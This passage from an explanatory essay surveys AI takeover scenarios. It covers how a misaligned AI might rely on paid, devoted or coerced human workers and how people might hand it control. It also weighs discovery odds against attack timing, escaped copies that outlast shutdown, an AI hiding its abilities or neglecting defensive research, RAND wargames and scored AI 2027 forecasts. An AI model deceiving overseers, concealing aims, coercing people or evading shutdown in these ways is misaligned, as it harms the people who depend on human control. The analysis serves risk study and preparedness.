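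The robots would arrive too slowly to replace everyone, since even a tenth of the world's workers is more than 300 million people. But if Cotra is right that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, Sable could let the rest of the economy shrink. A tenth of 30 million is 3 million, about as many humanoids as Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make in a year by the end of 2030. However, their estimate covers how many robots factories could produce, not whether those robots could replace workers with skills such as repairing transformers.

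Alexander thinks the plot doesn't need a plague. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who thought people would be too sensible to let a misaligned AI run the economy. As a result, he argues, Sable has to gain control through hacking and disease, when companies would have handed it over anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on their book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible story. They say they could have made Sable superintelligent right after the test, but even then it would have needed people to run a laboratory and its power supply during the week of molecular experiments.

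The careers organization 80,000 Hours retold the story in a 40-minute video, which it presents on the page *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes from the book and gives two main reasons for them. The video had to be simple, and its makers wanted Sable to resemble current AI systems. Their Sable therefore reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one huge mind, and retrains itself directly. They also simplified the pandemic, which comes in several waves in the book. The changes remove the invented computing technique that Alexander disliked, which suggests that the plot doesn't depend on it, but Sable still needs people as much as it does in the book.

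### Taking over one country first

Alexey Turchin wrote his story for readers who doubt that superintelligence or nanotechnology is possible. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI takes power in one country, builds robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world. It might secretly advise a politician who wins an election, run an electronic government, or stage a coup. Turchin limits the takeover to one country because different governments would require different methods. A secret adviser might work in North Korea and an elected puppet in the United States, but it would be hard to take over every country at once.

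A captured government would give the AI a workforce that already takes orders. The government could approve power plants, pay for factories and keep the work classified, as the US government did with the Manhattan Project. Most workers would believe they were serving their country.

The next stage is less convincing. Turchin thinks building the robots might take around a year. He also thinks the robots would need an economy comparable to the whole world's, and that the AI would tend to build this economy underground to keep it secret. A country with a twentieth of the world's output would have to double it more than four times to reach that size. At one doubling a year, which is about what Forethought and Binder estimate for robot factories, that would take over four years. The country would also need foreign equipment to make chips, since no country today makes the most advanced ones entirely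 by itself.

The AI might manage with a much smaller economy if it only wanted to keep itself running. It would still be easiest to attack during these years, as Turchin acknowledges, and other AIs could use the time to take over other countries.

The researcher Carl Shulman describes a more open approach in the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023). In his scenario, an AI threatens the world with biological weapons but offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. A government that accepted would provide workers and factories, so the AI wouldn't have to rule in secret. But the AI would be relying on people who knew what they were helping and might change their minds.

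### Paid workers and believers

AI systems have already begun to hire people. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a marketplace that opened in February 2026, where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can pay people to make deliveries, take photos or attend events. By the next morning, 130 people had offered their services. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 jobs on the site and found that software had posted about a third of them. Some of that software may have been following a person's instructions.

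An AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop it runs in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2026). The company behind it, Andon Labs, formally employs them and guarantees their pay. An AI acting in secret would need a company like this to sign the contracts, or a person willing to set one up.

People may also tolerate worse treatment from an AI than from a human boss. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 workers do repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They reacted less emotionally to a machine's judgment than to a person's. This makes it more plausible that people would accept an AI as a boss, but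 it is weak evidence about whether they would keep working for one they thought might kill them.

In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could start its own cult or religion. Its followers could know they were working for an AI, so it could give them tasks it had to hide from ordinary employees. Most followers wouldn't know how to run a power plant, but the AI might instruct them through cameras and earpieces, as Cotra suggested. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee guesses that such guidance could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything.

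A large group of followers would also struggle to keep a secret. If each had a 1% chance of going to the authorities in a given year, a group of 100 would have a 37% chance of going the year unreported, and a group of 1,000 would have a 0.004% chance. An AI that needed thousands of people would therefore have to hide its plans from most of them, or work in a country where the authorities were on its side.

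### Forced workers

Cotra worries about the point at which an AI needs only a few hundred people, because a criminal gang can threaten that many. Threatening tens of millions takes something like a state, and states need people to enforce their threats. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian governments rely on human security forces, whose members can question or refuse orders. If an AI needed 30 million forced workers and one guard for every 20, it would need 1.5 million guards.

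An AI could probably automate guarding workers before it could automate their work. Watching people through cameras and threatening them with armed drones takes less dexterity than repairing a pump. The AI might therefore be able to force people to work years before it could do without them.

Dictatorships have forced millions of people to dig canals and mine ore, work that a guard can easily check. Skilled work is harder to force, because a technician could set a machine slightly wrong and blame the fault on wear. If the AI had spared the technician because it lacked the technician's knowledge, it might not be able to tell sabotage from an honest mistake. It could compare the technician's work with that of others in the same job, but this would work poorly for specialists with few colleagues.

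Lee expects the number of people an AI needs to stay far above a few thousand, spread over many countries. An AI that rules one country can't threaten a miner in Chile, but it can buy what the mine produces, and the miner need not know who the customer is. An AI could combine these methods, using force on a few people who know too much and leaving nearly everyone else in an ordinary job, so it may have to coerce far fewer people than it needs.

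### Giving an AI control voluntarily

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a March 2025 essay that reflects only its author's views, argues that an AI won't have to seize power grids or financial systems because people will enthusiastically hand them over. In its example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to trade shares. One has a team that checks every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AI really is better than human traders, the careless firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earn much more money.

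The same pressure applies to choosing an AI. People want the one that performs best on the widest range of tasks, and they connect it to anything it can improve. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the best one available, so it would already be running much of the economy.

Going back would mean large losses. Suppose a hospital saves 100 lives a week, and then 200 after it adopts an AI. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a level that people recently accepted, but they would now see the removal as letting 100 patients a week die. The essay also describes how the US government considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes as a tribute when Thomas Edison died in 1931. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and might kill people, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

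*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in management and the armed forces. Companies replace managers with AI to avoid falling behind their competitors. AI then speeds up business so much that people need more AI to keep up. Governments can't easily remove AI from their militaries either, because their countries would be outmatched.

These arguments give good reason to expect that an AI could gain control of infrastructure without breaking into it, but they do less to explain how it would come to run that infrastructure without people. The details of building an independent base are outside the scope of the MIRI essay, and the investment firm that blindly follows its AI still pays a technician to replace its servers.

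Lee's prediction that companies will leave the last 1% of a job to people assumes that the companies' owners want profit. However, if owners had handed over management to an AI that decided how companies spent their money, it could automate the last 1% anyway and describe this as protection against strikes or pandemics. Owners might object to the cost, but only if they noticed it among thousands of investments they no longer examined.

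Governments might also have less reason to protect the people who lost their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled these roles, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker. People might then have little say in whether an AI replaced the last workers.

### How long people would stay useful

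An AI that needs people has a reason to treat them well enough that they keep working. The hope in *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* depends on this reason, which disappears once the AI can get the work done more cheaply without people.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts this limit into a mathematical model. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing without them and 1 if they add nothing. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most 1 − *θ* of the resources, because that is all their cooperation is worth to it. People and the AI can both gain from working together only if

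*θ* < 1 − *x*,

where *x* is the share people need to live as well as they did before AI, or the share it takes to keep them working, whichever is larger.

AI also makes resources more useful to people, which reduces the share they need. If it makes resources five times as productive, people can live as well as before on a fifth of them. If that is also enough to keep people working, cooperation can benefit both sides until the AI could produce 80% of its output without people. The AI's capability doesn't matter by itself, because an AI that is twice as capable gains twice as much from cooperating but can also produce twice as much alone.

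People can get more if they are able to do damage. If they could destroy a fraction *γ* of what the AI could produce at full strength, the condition for a deal that leaves them as well off as before becomes

*x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

An AI that could produce 90% of its output without people would then still have reason to leave them a fifth of the resources if they could destroy more than another tenth of its output. Power plant crews might be able to do that much damage by switching off its electricity. But Mohseni expects *γ* to shrink as the AI becomes more productive, unless people's ability to do damage grows just as fast.

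Even an AI that depends completely on people might not treat them well. If it is a much better negotiator, it can offer them only enough to keep them working, which might be less than they had before AI. Competition among workers makes this easier, because when several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A company that makes something no one else can make has much more bargaining power than a power plant crew that the AI can replace with another crew.

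This could divide people just as the AI's need for them shrinks. In one of Mohseni's calculated examples, a small group that controls something essential stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else comes to depend much earlier on the AI caring about them. The last few thousand essential workers might therefore be very well paid, and so might have the least immediate reason to stop the AI even though they would be in the best position to do it. Cotra's "willing defectors" could be people like these.

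Biology and economic history give some support to the view that being useful protects the weaker partner only temporarily. Cells have kept their mitochondria, which supply them with energy, for more than a billion years. But one microbe lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. In the United States, most horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

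Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for people kept appearing, or if Lee is right about the last 1%, cooperation could last much longer. An AI that no longer needed people might also leave them alone if it didn't want anything they had. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, expects that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. But he makes an exception if anyone can turn energy into more computing power, because it might then be profitable to let people starve and use the energy for AI.

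A promise to keep sharing would help only if the AI couldn't break it after becoming independent. Without a binding promise, people in the model halt the transition if they expect to end up worse off. To halt it in time, they would have to know how capable the AI was. But an AI that expected people to stop it would have a reason to hide its abilities, even if it meant them no harm.

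## Whether people would notice and stop it

An AI that tried to take over early would still depend on the people it was attacking. If it waited until it could do without them, someone would first have to build the mines, power plants and factories it needed, which are hard to hide. People might gladly build them, but the AI would then have to conceal its aims until the work was done.

### The cost of waiting

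Even a small chance of discovery adds up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that people have a 2% chance each month of finding out what the AI intends. The chance that they still don't know after three years is

0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.48.

Nobody knows the real monthly chance, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Chance of discovery each month | Still undetected after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
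|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 9% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 0.2% |

A high chance of discovery could also make the AI attack sooner. Suppose an attack today would succeed half the time, an attack in three years would succeed 90% of the time, and discovery would always end the plan. If the chance of discovery were 2% a month, the AI would have a 48% chance of staying hidden for three years. Waiting would then give it a 43% chance of success (0.48 × 0.9), so it would do better to attack at once. At 1% a month, waiting would give it a 63% chance. Closer watching could therefore provoke an earlier attack, which people would have a better chance of surviving but less time to prepare for.

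Another company might also build a stronger AI in the meantime. If there were also a 2% chance of that each month, the first AI's chance of going three years undisturbed would fall to 23%.

These figures assume that the chance of discovery stays the same, but it might fall as people get used to relying on the AI. Discovery also doesn't always end the plan. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using an AI that it has reason to distrust.

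### Seeing the factories without seeing the danger

Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger expected people to notice an AI practicing chipmaking or grid repair. But this practice would not alarm a company that had deployed the AI to do that work.

Inspectors could look for choices that made less commercial sense, such as a site making its own spare parts when buying them would be cheaper. Suppose that 1 in 100 AI-run industrial projects secretly served a takeover, and that 80% of those made their own parts. Suppose also that 20% of the harmless projects did so, because their owners feared shortages. Out of 10,000 projects, the inspectors would flag 80 dangerous ones and 1,980 harmless ones, so about 96% of their alarms would be false. They would need other evidence to tell the two apart, and companies would soon complain about the inspections.

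Even people who recognized the danger might not be able to stop it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes several short stories in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone. In one, robots gain legal rights, do almost all the work and come to outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People see what is happening and protest, but they no longer have the money or votes to stop it. The outcome resembles that of the composite story, although nothing was kept secret.

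In another story, robotics companies acquire fleets of robots that can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. The build-up is visible, and governments feel threatened. But the public argues about whether the fleets could fight, alarm about them becomes a partisan issue, and most legislatures can't agree on any rules.

In a third story, which reverses the usual order, two AI systems first win a war with the help of human supporters and keep the survivors comfortable. They then privately build enough robots to run an economy without people. The survivors don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate national security questions, though noticing at this point would probably not have saved them.

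Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and don't estimate how likely any of the stories is. The stories are still useful for checking the table's assumption, above, that discovery is the main obstacle.

### Switching it off

The most common answer to takeover stories is that people could turn the AI off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this often works, since an operator can disconnect a model that runs on known machines. Shutdown works if people recognize the danger in time, can reach all the machines involved, and can stop them without causing greater harm.

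The number of copies affects the second of these conditions. Vox points out that models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers, so switching off one data center wouldn't stop them. A company that controls all of those data centers could still shut its model down everywhere, but it would be much harder to stop copies that had escaped to computers the company didn't know about.

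Players faced that problem in an exercise in Washington, D.C., based on *AI 2027*. The AI went rogue so obviously that everyone agreed to act and unplugged the servers internationally. But according to a participant's account in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone and rebuild its power.

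The exercise couldn't test that judgment. The outcome would depend partly on how much hardware the AI needed. A superintelligence that needed a whole data center couldn't hide on a few ordinary machines, though one that ran on a gaming computer could. Even then, it would have lost its factories and have to start again among people who knew it existed. It might spend years regaining their trust or working through people who didn't know what it was.

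Someone must also have the authority to turn the AI off. A technician can cut the power to one building, a company can withdraw its own model, and a government can give orders to companies in its territory. None of them can order a shutdown in another country. Sienicki and Sienicki write that a shutdown plan should specify who can authorize the shutdown, what to stop, and which services must continue by other means. Automatic limits could act on warning signs before anyone understood the problem. But stopping the AI wouldn't undo what people and other machines had already done on its instructions.

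The last condition becomes harder to meet as people rely on the AI for more. An organization might keep the legal right to switch it off and the keys to the server room, yet have no other way to run a hospital or deliver food. Sienicki and Sienicki say that backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures would make switching it off less disruptive. The backups would have to be independent of the AI, because a hospital whose spare system ran on another copy of the same model would have no usable backup.

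Suppose a shutdown would cause 100,000 deaths but prevent a takeover that would kill 8 billion people. The shutdown would save lives on average if the chance of takeover was more than 1 in 80,000. Few officials would act on odds like that. The public would blame them for the deaths, and they could never show that the shutdown had prevented anything. They might also face such odds every month. Repeated shutdowns would then be unbearable, and they would do better to rely less on the AI.

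### RAND's studies

In May 2025, RAND, a US research organization, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for scenarios that would prove this wrong. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate, but not whether it would want to.

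The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out disease. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team considered mass-producing very strong greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, though it was unclear to them how AI would be instrumental in it.

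An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people to help while hiding what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

An AI's need to hide conflicts with its need to run without people, as in the timing problem. To heat the climate, for example, it would have to organize industrial-scale chemical production while evading international monitoring.

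In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns for action on such risks, disputes the study's conclusions. It objects that the team gave no reason why a more intelligent AI would limit itself to these three methods. It also points out that taking control rarely requires killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

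This is a fair criticism of using the study to judge takeover risk, since people could permanently lose control even if everyone survived. The comparison with Rotterdam leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could occupy the Netherlands. An AI would need soldiers, police or robots to do the same. But if people did surrender, the AI could build its factories openly while existing workers kept it running.

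*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, November 2025) examines what a government could do if a rogue AI had already spread around the world. It covers three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: using nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI programs to fight the rogue one.

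Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. The explosions might not damage equipment inside buildings, but they could wreck power grids. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for the start of a war. The internet has too many alternative routes for anyone to shut it down completely, and even a partial shutdown would disrupt essential services. The specialized programs are speculative and might themselves escape control.

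For these findings, Vermeer assumes the AI can already survive without human maintainers. The paper doesn't cover local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, or efforts to deter or persuade the AI, though Vermeer thinks both are probably critical to an overall strategy. An AI that still needed human workers would be much more vulnerable, and people could damage its power supply without having to black out whole continents.

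In *Infinite Potential*, another RAND team (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) ran the same exercise four times. The players acted as senior US security officials advising the president after rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. An AI could exploit this by making its attack look like China's. People would then notice the attack at once but might respond by starting a war with China.

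Many players also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI was responsible, because it had spread through so many computer systems. The organizers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise is little evidence of how likely it is. The players wanted better ways to analyze such attacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) likewise recommends that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures in advance.

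### Defenders with strong AI

These exercises and studies deal mainly with what people could do using tools they already have. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that people would have much better tools by the time a superintelligence could threaten them. He objects that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes, even though medicine in the story has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

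He starts with the biological attack that kills nearly everyone in the story. He suggests that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling people immediately when they were infected could reduce it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system could reduce it by another factor of 1.5. If these effects multiplied, the total reduction would be

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

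In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 15 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that below one, and the outbreak would die out. A pathogen designed by a superintelligence might spread better than measles or get around some of the defenses. But Buterin also expects sensors to detect unfamiliar viruses early, which would make it hard for a disease to spread worldwide unnoticed.

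He doesn't think this would give people a clean victory, and he accepts that it wouldn't stop tiny armed drones. But it might be enough to deter the AI, because an AI that already had a powerful position would risk losing it if an attack even partly failed.

Buterin names three conditions for these defenses to work. The local authorities that run physical security must not all be under the control of the same AI. The AI must not be able to hack every country's or city's defenses at once. And it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

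He thinks the first condition depends on choices governments haven't made yet. He is more optimistic about the second than most security experts, because developers with strong AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the story assumes. For the third, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can warn them about manipulation. At first, it might be enough to protect politicians, officials and other important decision-makers.

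In *AI 2027*, the first condition has probably failed before the attack, because the United States and China have both replaced their AIs with Consensus-1. Buterin takes this as a reason not to let a single AI become so dominant, even one that people believe is safe.

### Whose side the rivals would be on

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, which the team had kept simple, and that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. His main objection is that in this ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. If every superintelligence is misaligned, no strong AI is left to build the defenses, and the misaligned ones can sabotage any defenses that threaten their plans.

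More companies might not solve this. In the comments on the post, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the same fault could appear in all of them. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains.

A third commenter wasn't so sure that AIs would join forces against people. If three AIs took over together, each might get a third of the resources, while one that helped people defeat the other two might negotiate for 80%. If the joint takeover had a 90% chance of success and an AI that failed got nothing, joining it would be worth 30% of the resources on average. Siding with people would be worth more if that side's chance of winning was above 37.5%. But people would need a way to make the AI keep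 its promise afterwards, and the AI would have to trust them to keep theirs. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful.

Kokotajlo also doubts that friendly AIs could keep up. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders hadn't considered. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects making an AI safe would delay a company by more than that.

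Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, answered that a six-month lead might not matter if robots and factories took years to build. If the number of robots doubled every year, a defender six months behind would have about 70% as many as the leader. A lead in research could matter much more, especially if it produced a new weapon or a way to disable the defender's machines. A friendly rival would therefore be more useful the slower the physical build-up was and the harder it was to bypass with an invention.

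Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would build the defenses in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, either before the problem appeared or after. But far more people would have a reason to pay for protection against a deadly disease, and they could start before they suspected any AI of planning to release one.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also discussed whether people would notice if an AI held back on defensive research. Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas and having human experts make a separate list. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo compared the problem to outsiders judging OpenAI. They might want the company to adopt reforms that would limit its power, but they disagree about which ones, so it can neglect some without anyone treating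 that as proof of bad intent. An AI could likewise support many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

Finnveden replied that a company has much more influence over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that this would matter if the whole company distrusted the AI. But he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and were busy worrying about competitors, terrorists and China, while a few junior employees had doubts.

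## What a story can show, and why it is not a forecast

Buterin and Kokotajlo argued partly about invented details, such as how many companies have a strong AI and how many months separate them. Changing those details can change who wins in the story. How much that matters depends on the story's purpose.

### Kinds of imagined future

Writers imagine the future for several purposes, and a different objection counts against each.

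| Kind | What it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | An imagined case that shows what follows from some assumptions | The conclusion doesn't follow, or the assumptions contradict one another |
| Intuition pump | A thought experiment that gives people a strong feeling about the answer without proving it | The feeling disappears when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter |
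| Illustration | A story about one way something could happen | A step that couldn't happen |
| Scenario | A detailed course of events for planning or debate | Events that don't fit together, or a starting point unlike the real one |
| Forecast | A claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability | The event doesn't happen on time, or the forecaster's probabilities don't match how often such events happen |

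Bostrom's story of an AI that builds paperclip factories is a thought experiment, so it doesn't need a paperclip company that plans to build such an AI. The story would be flawed, though, if building the factories didn't follow from the AI's goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" and recommended testing one by turning its knobs, which means changing details to see whether the feeling survives. If the contractors in the composite story knew they were building data centers, the buildings had doors, and the local newspaper had printed the plans, the AI would end up with just as much land and electricity. The story would be much less eerie, though, so some of its effect comes from the secrecy and the blank walls.

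Scenarios can be useful even though most of them never come true. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, has gone very badly for the United States or humanity. It then looks for possible causes. Someone can plan for five such failures without believing that all five will happen.

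Forecasts are easier to check than stories, but one outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If an event given a 10% chance happens, the forecaster may have been unlucky, but if 40 out of 100 such events happen, the forecaster was badly wrong.

### What the authors say about their stories

Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable as an illustration. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website, they say they chose the plot because it was plausible and easy to write. They can't predict which breakthroughs will come or in what order, just as they can't predict the exact weather a month from now. They are also unsure how soon anything like the story could happen, but they set it close to the present because a later date would have meant inventing more technology.

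They also think that an accurate account of the future would make a worse story. A writer explaining social media to someone in 1925 would first have had to explain many other unfamiliar technologies, and the result would have sounded absurd. They therefore call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

The page lists other ways the story could start. AI might suddenly get much better at learning or remembering. Progress might stall for years until researchers found a better algorithm. Or AI might spread slowly through the economy, with people patching each problem, until one ordinary day AIs working together could exclude people. Yudkowsky and Soares think any specific path is probably wrong, and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

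Treating the story as an illustration protects it from a lot of criticism, but also limits how much real events can support it. If a company ran a test like Galvanic's and its AI didn't escape, the story would be no worse as an illustration, but an escape wouldn't confirm the rest of the plot either.

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer gives a similar disclaimer in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), in which an AI escapes its developers' control and defeats humanity. He says the story is neither a prediction nor pure fantasy, and that he doesn't expect AI to progress as fast as it does in the story.

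*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious scenario whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. Its introduction calls the story the team's best guess but also one of many possible futures, and compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the AI 2027 team, says they tried to get the main points right, such as when AI would become superhuman, whether it would be misaligned and how involved governments would get. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He recalls giving the specific goals of the AI in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%.

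Choosing the most likely event at every point wouldn't have produced a realistic history either. Lifland imagines something very strange that has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any one month, it probably won't happen. But the chance that it happens at least once in five years is

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.84.

A history without such surprises would therefore be unlikely, even if every month looked sensible. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, although critics could have attacked each one.

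The team also tried to write a hopeful ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a believable way for governments to slow down for that long. In the ending they published, a few extra months happen to be enough. Their failure to write the longer slowdown is some evidence that a safe outcome would be hard to reach, but it also reflects what they already believed about governments and the difficulty of alignment.

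### A scenario with dates

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the team's most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving was 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and less in each later year. Then 2027 would be the most likely year, but AGI would still probably arrive after 2029.

Kokotajlo had published a similar scenario in 2021, covering the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises how much he got right and also lists some misses. For example, he wrote that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. The praise isn't neutral, since the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write the newer scenario.

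In February, two of the AI 2027 team estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that the progress they could measure was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table gives some results from the two reviews.

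| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| How far China's best AI trails America's in mid-2026 | About six months | About four months, perhaps more |
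| China's government combines the country's AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The August review names public interest in AI as the scenario's biggest error. The survey the reviewers used showed no increase in interest. They think AI has still become much more prominent, and wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure. They may be right, though forecasters can often find a better-fitting measure once they know the result.

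Grading by pace is also forgiving, because any story that puts events in the right order will look on track at some speed. Kokotajlo tries to guard against this by first checking whether reality has diverged from the story. That check takes judgment, because when a predicted event hasn't happened, such as China's government combining its AI projects, it may be late or it may never happen.

In November, the team decided that one important measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress, was ahead of the story. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the team calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than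 three months earlier, even using its most aggressive model, the team had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The team's forecasts have moved in both directions since publication.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| End of 2025 | AI can code autonomously in the early 2030s; superintelligence arrives around 2034 |
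| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The April 2026 revision is from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The rows describe different milestones, so the changes aren't exact. Still, the team's January and November forecasts gave very different dates.

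Coverage of the forecast from the end of 2025 also shows how easily readers confuse a scenario with a forecast. The Irish Examiner ran a report headlined *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the article said that the new forecast gave no date for humanity's destruction. The team published a post that January to correct common misunderstandings, according to the AI Futures Project blog's list of posts.

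Not everyone accepts the November revision. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's findings are about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often think AI will have trouble moving from AI research to other fields, where it may lack data, and the findings don't address that.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers as much as some estimates assume. In informal polls, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made them even 7 times as fast, the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up, and their answers imply that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

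The predictions that can be scored so far are mostly about software, money, computing power and governments. The part that resembles the composite story begins with the robot zones of 2028. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that follows the predictions, has a category for claims it calls "Not Yet Testable". A good record on revenue is weak evidence about whether robots can repair a power plant or whether an AI would want to kill anyone. The first big test of the physical plot will be whether factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

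### Six steps and a vivid picture

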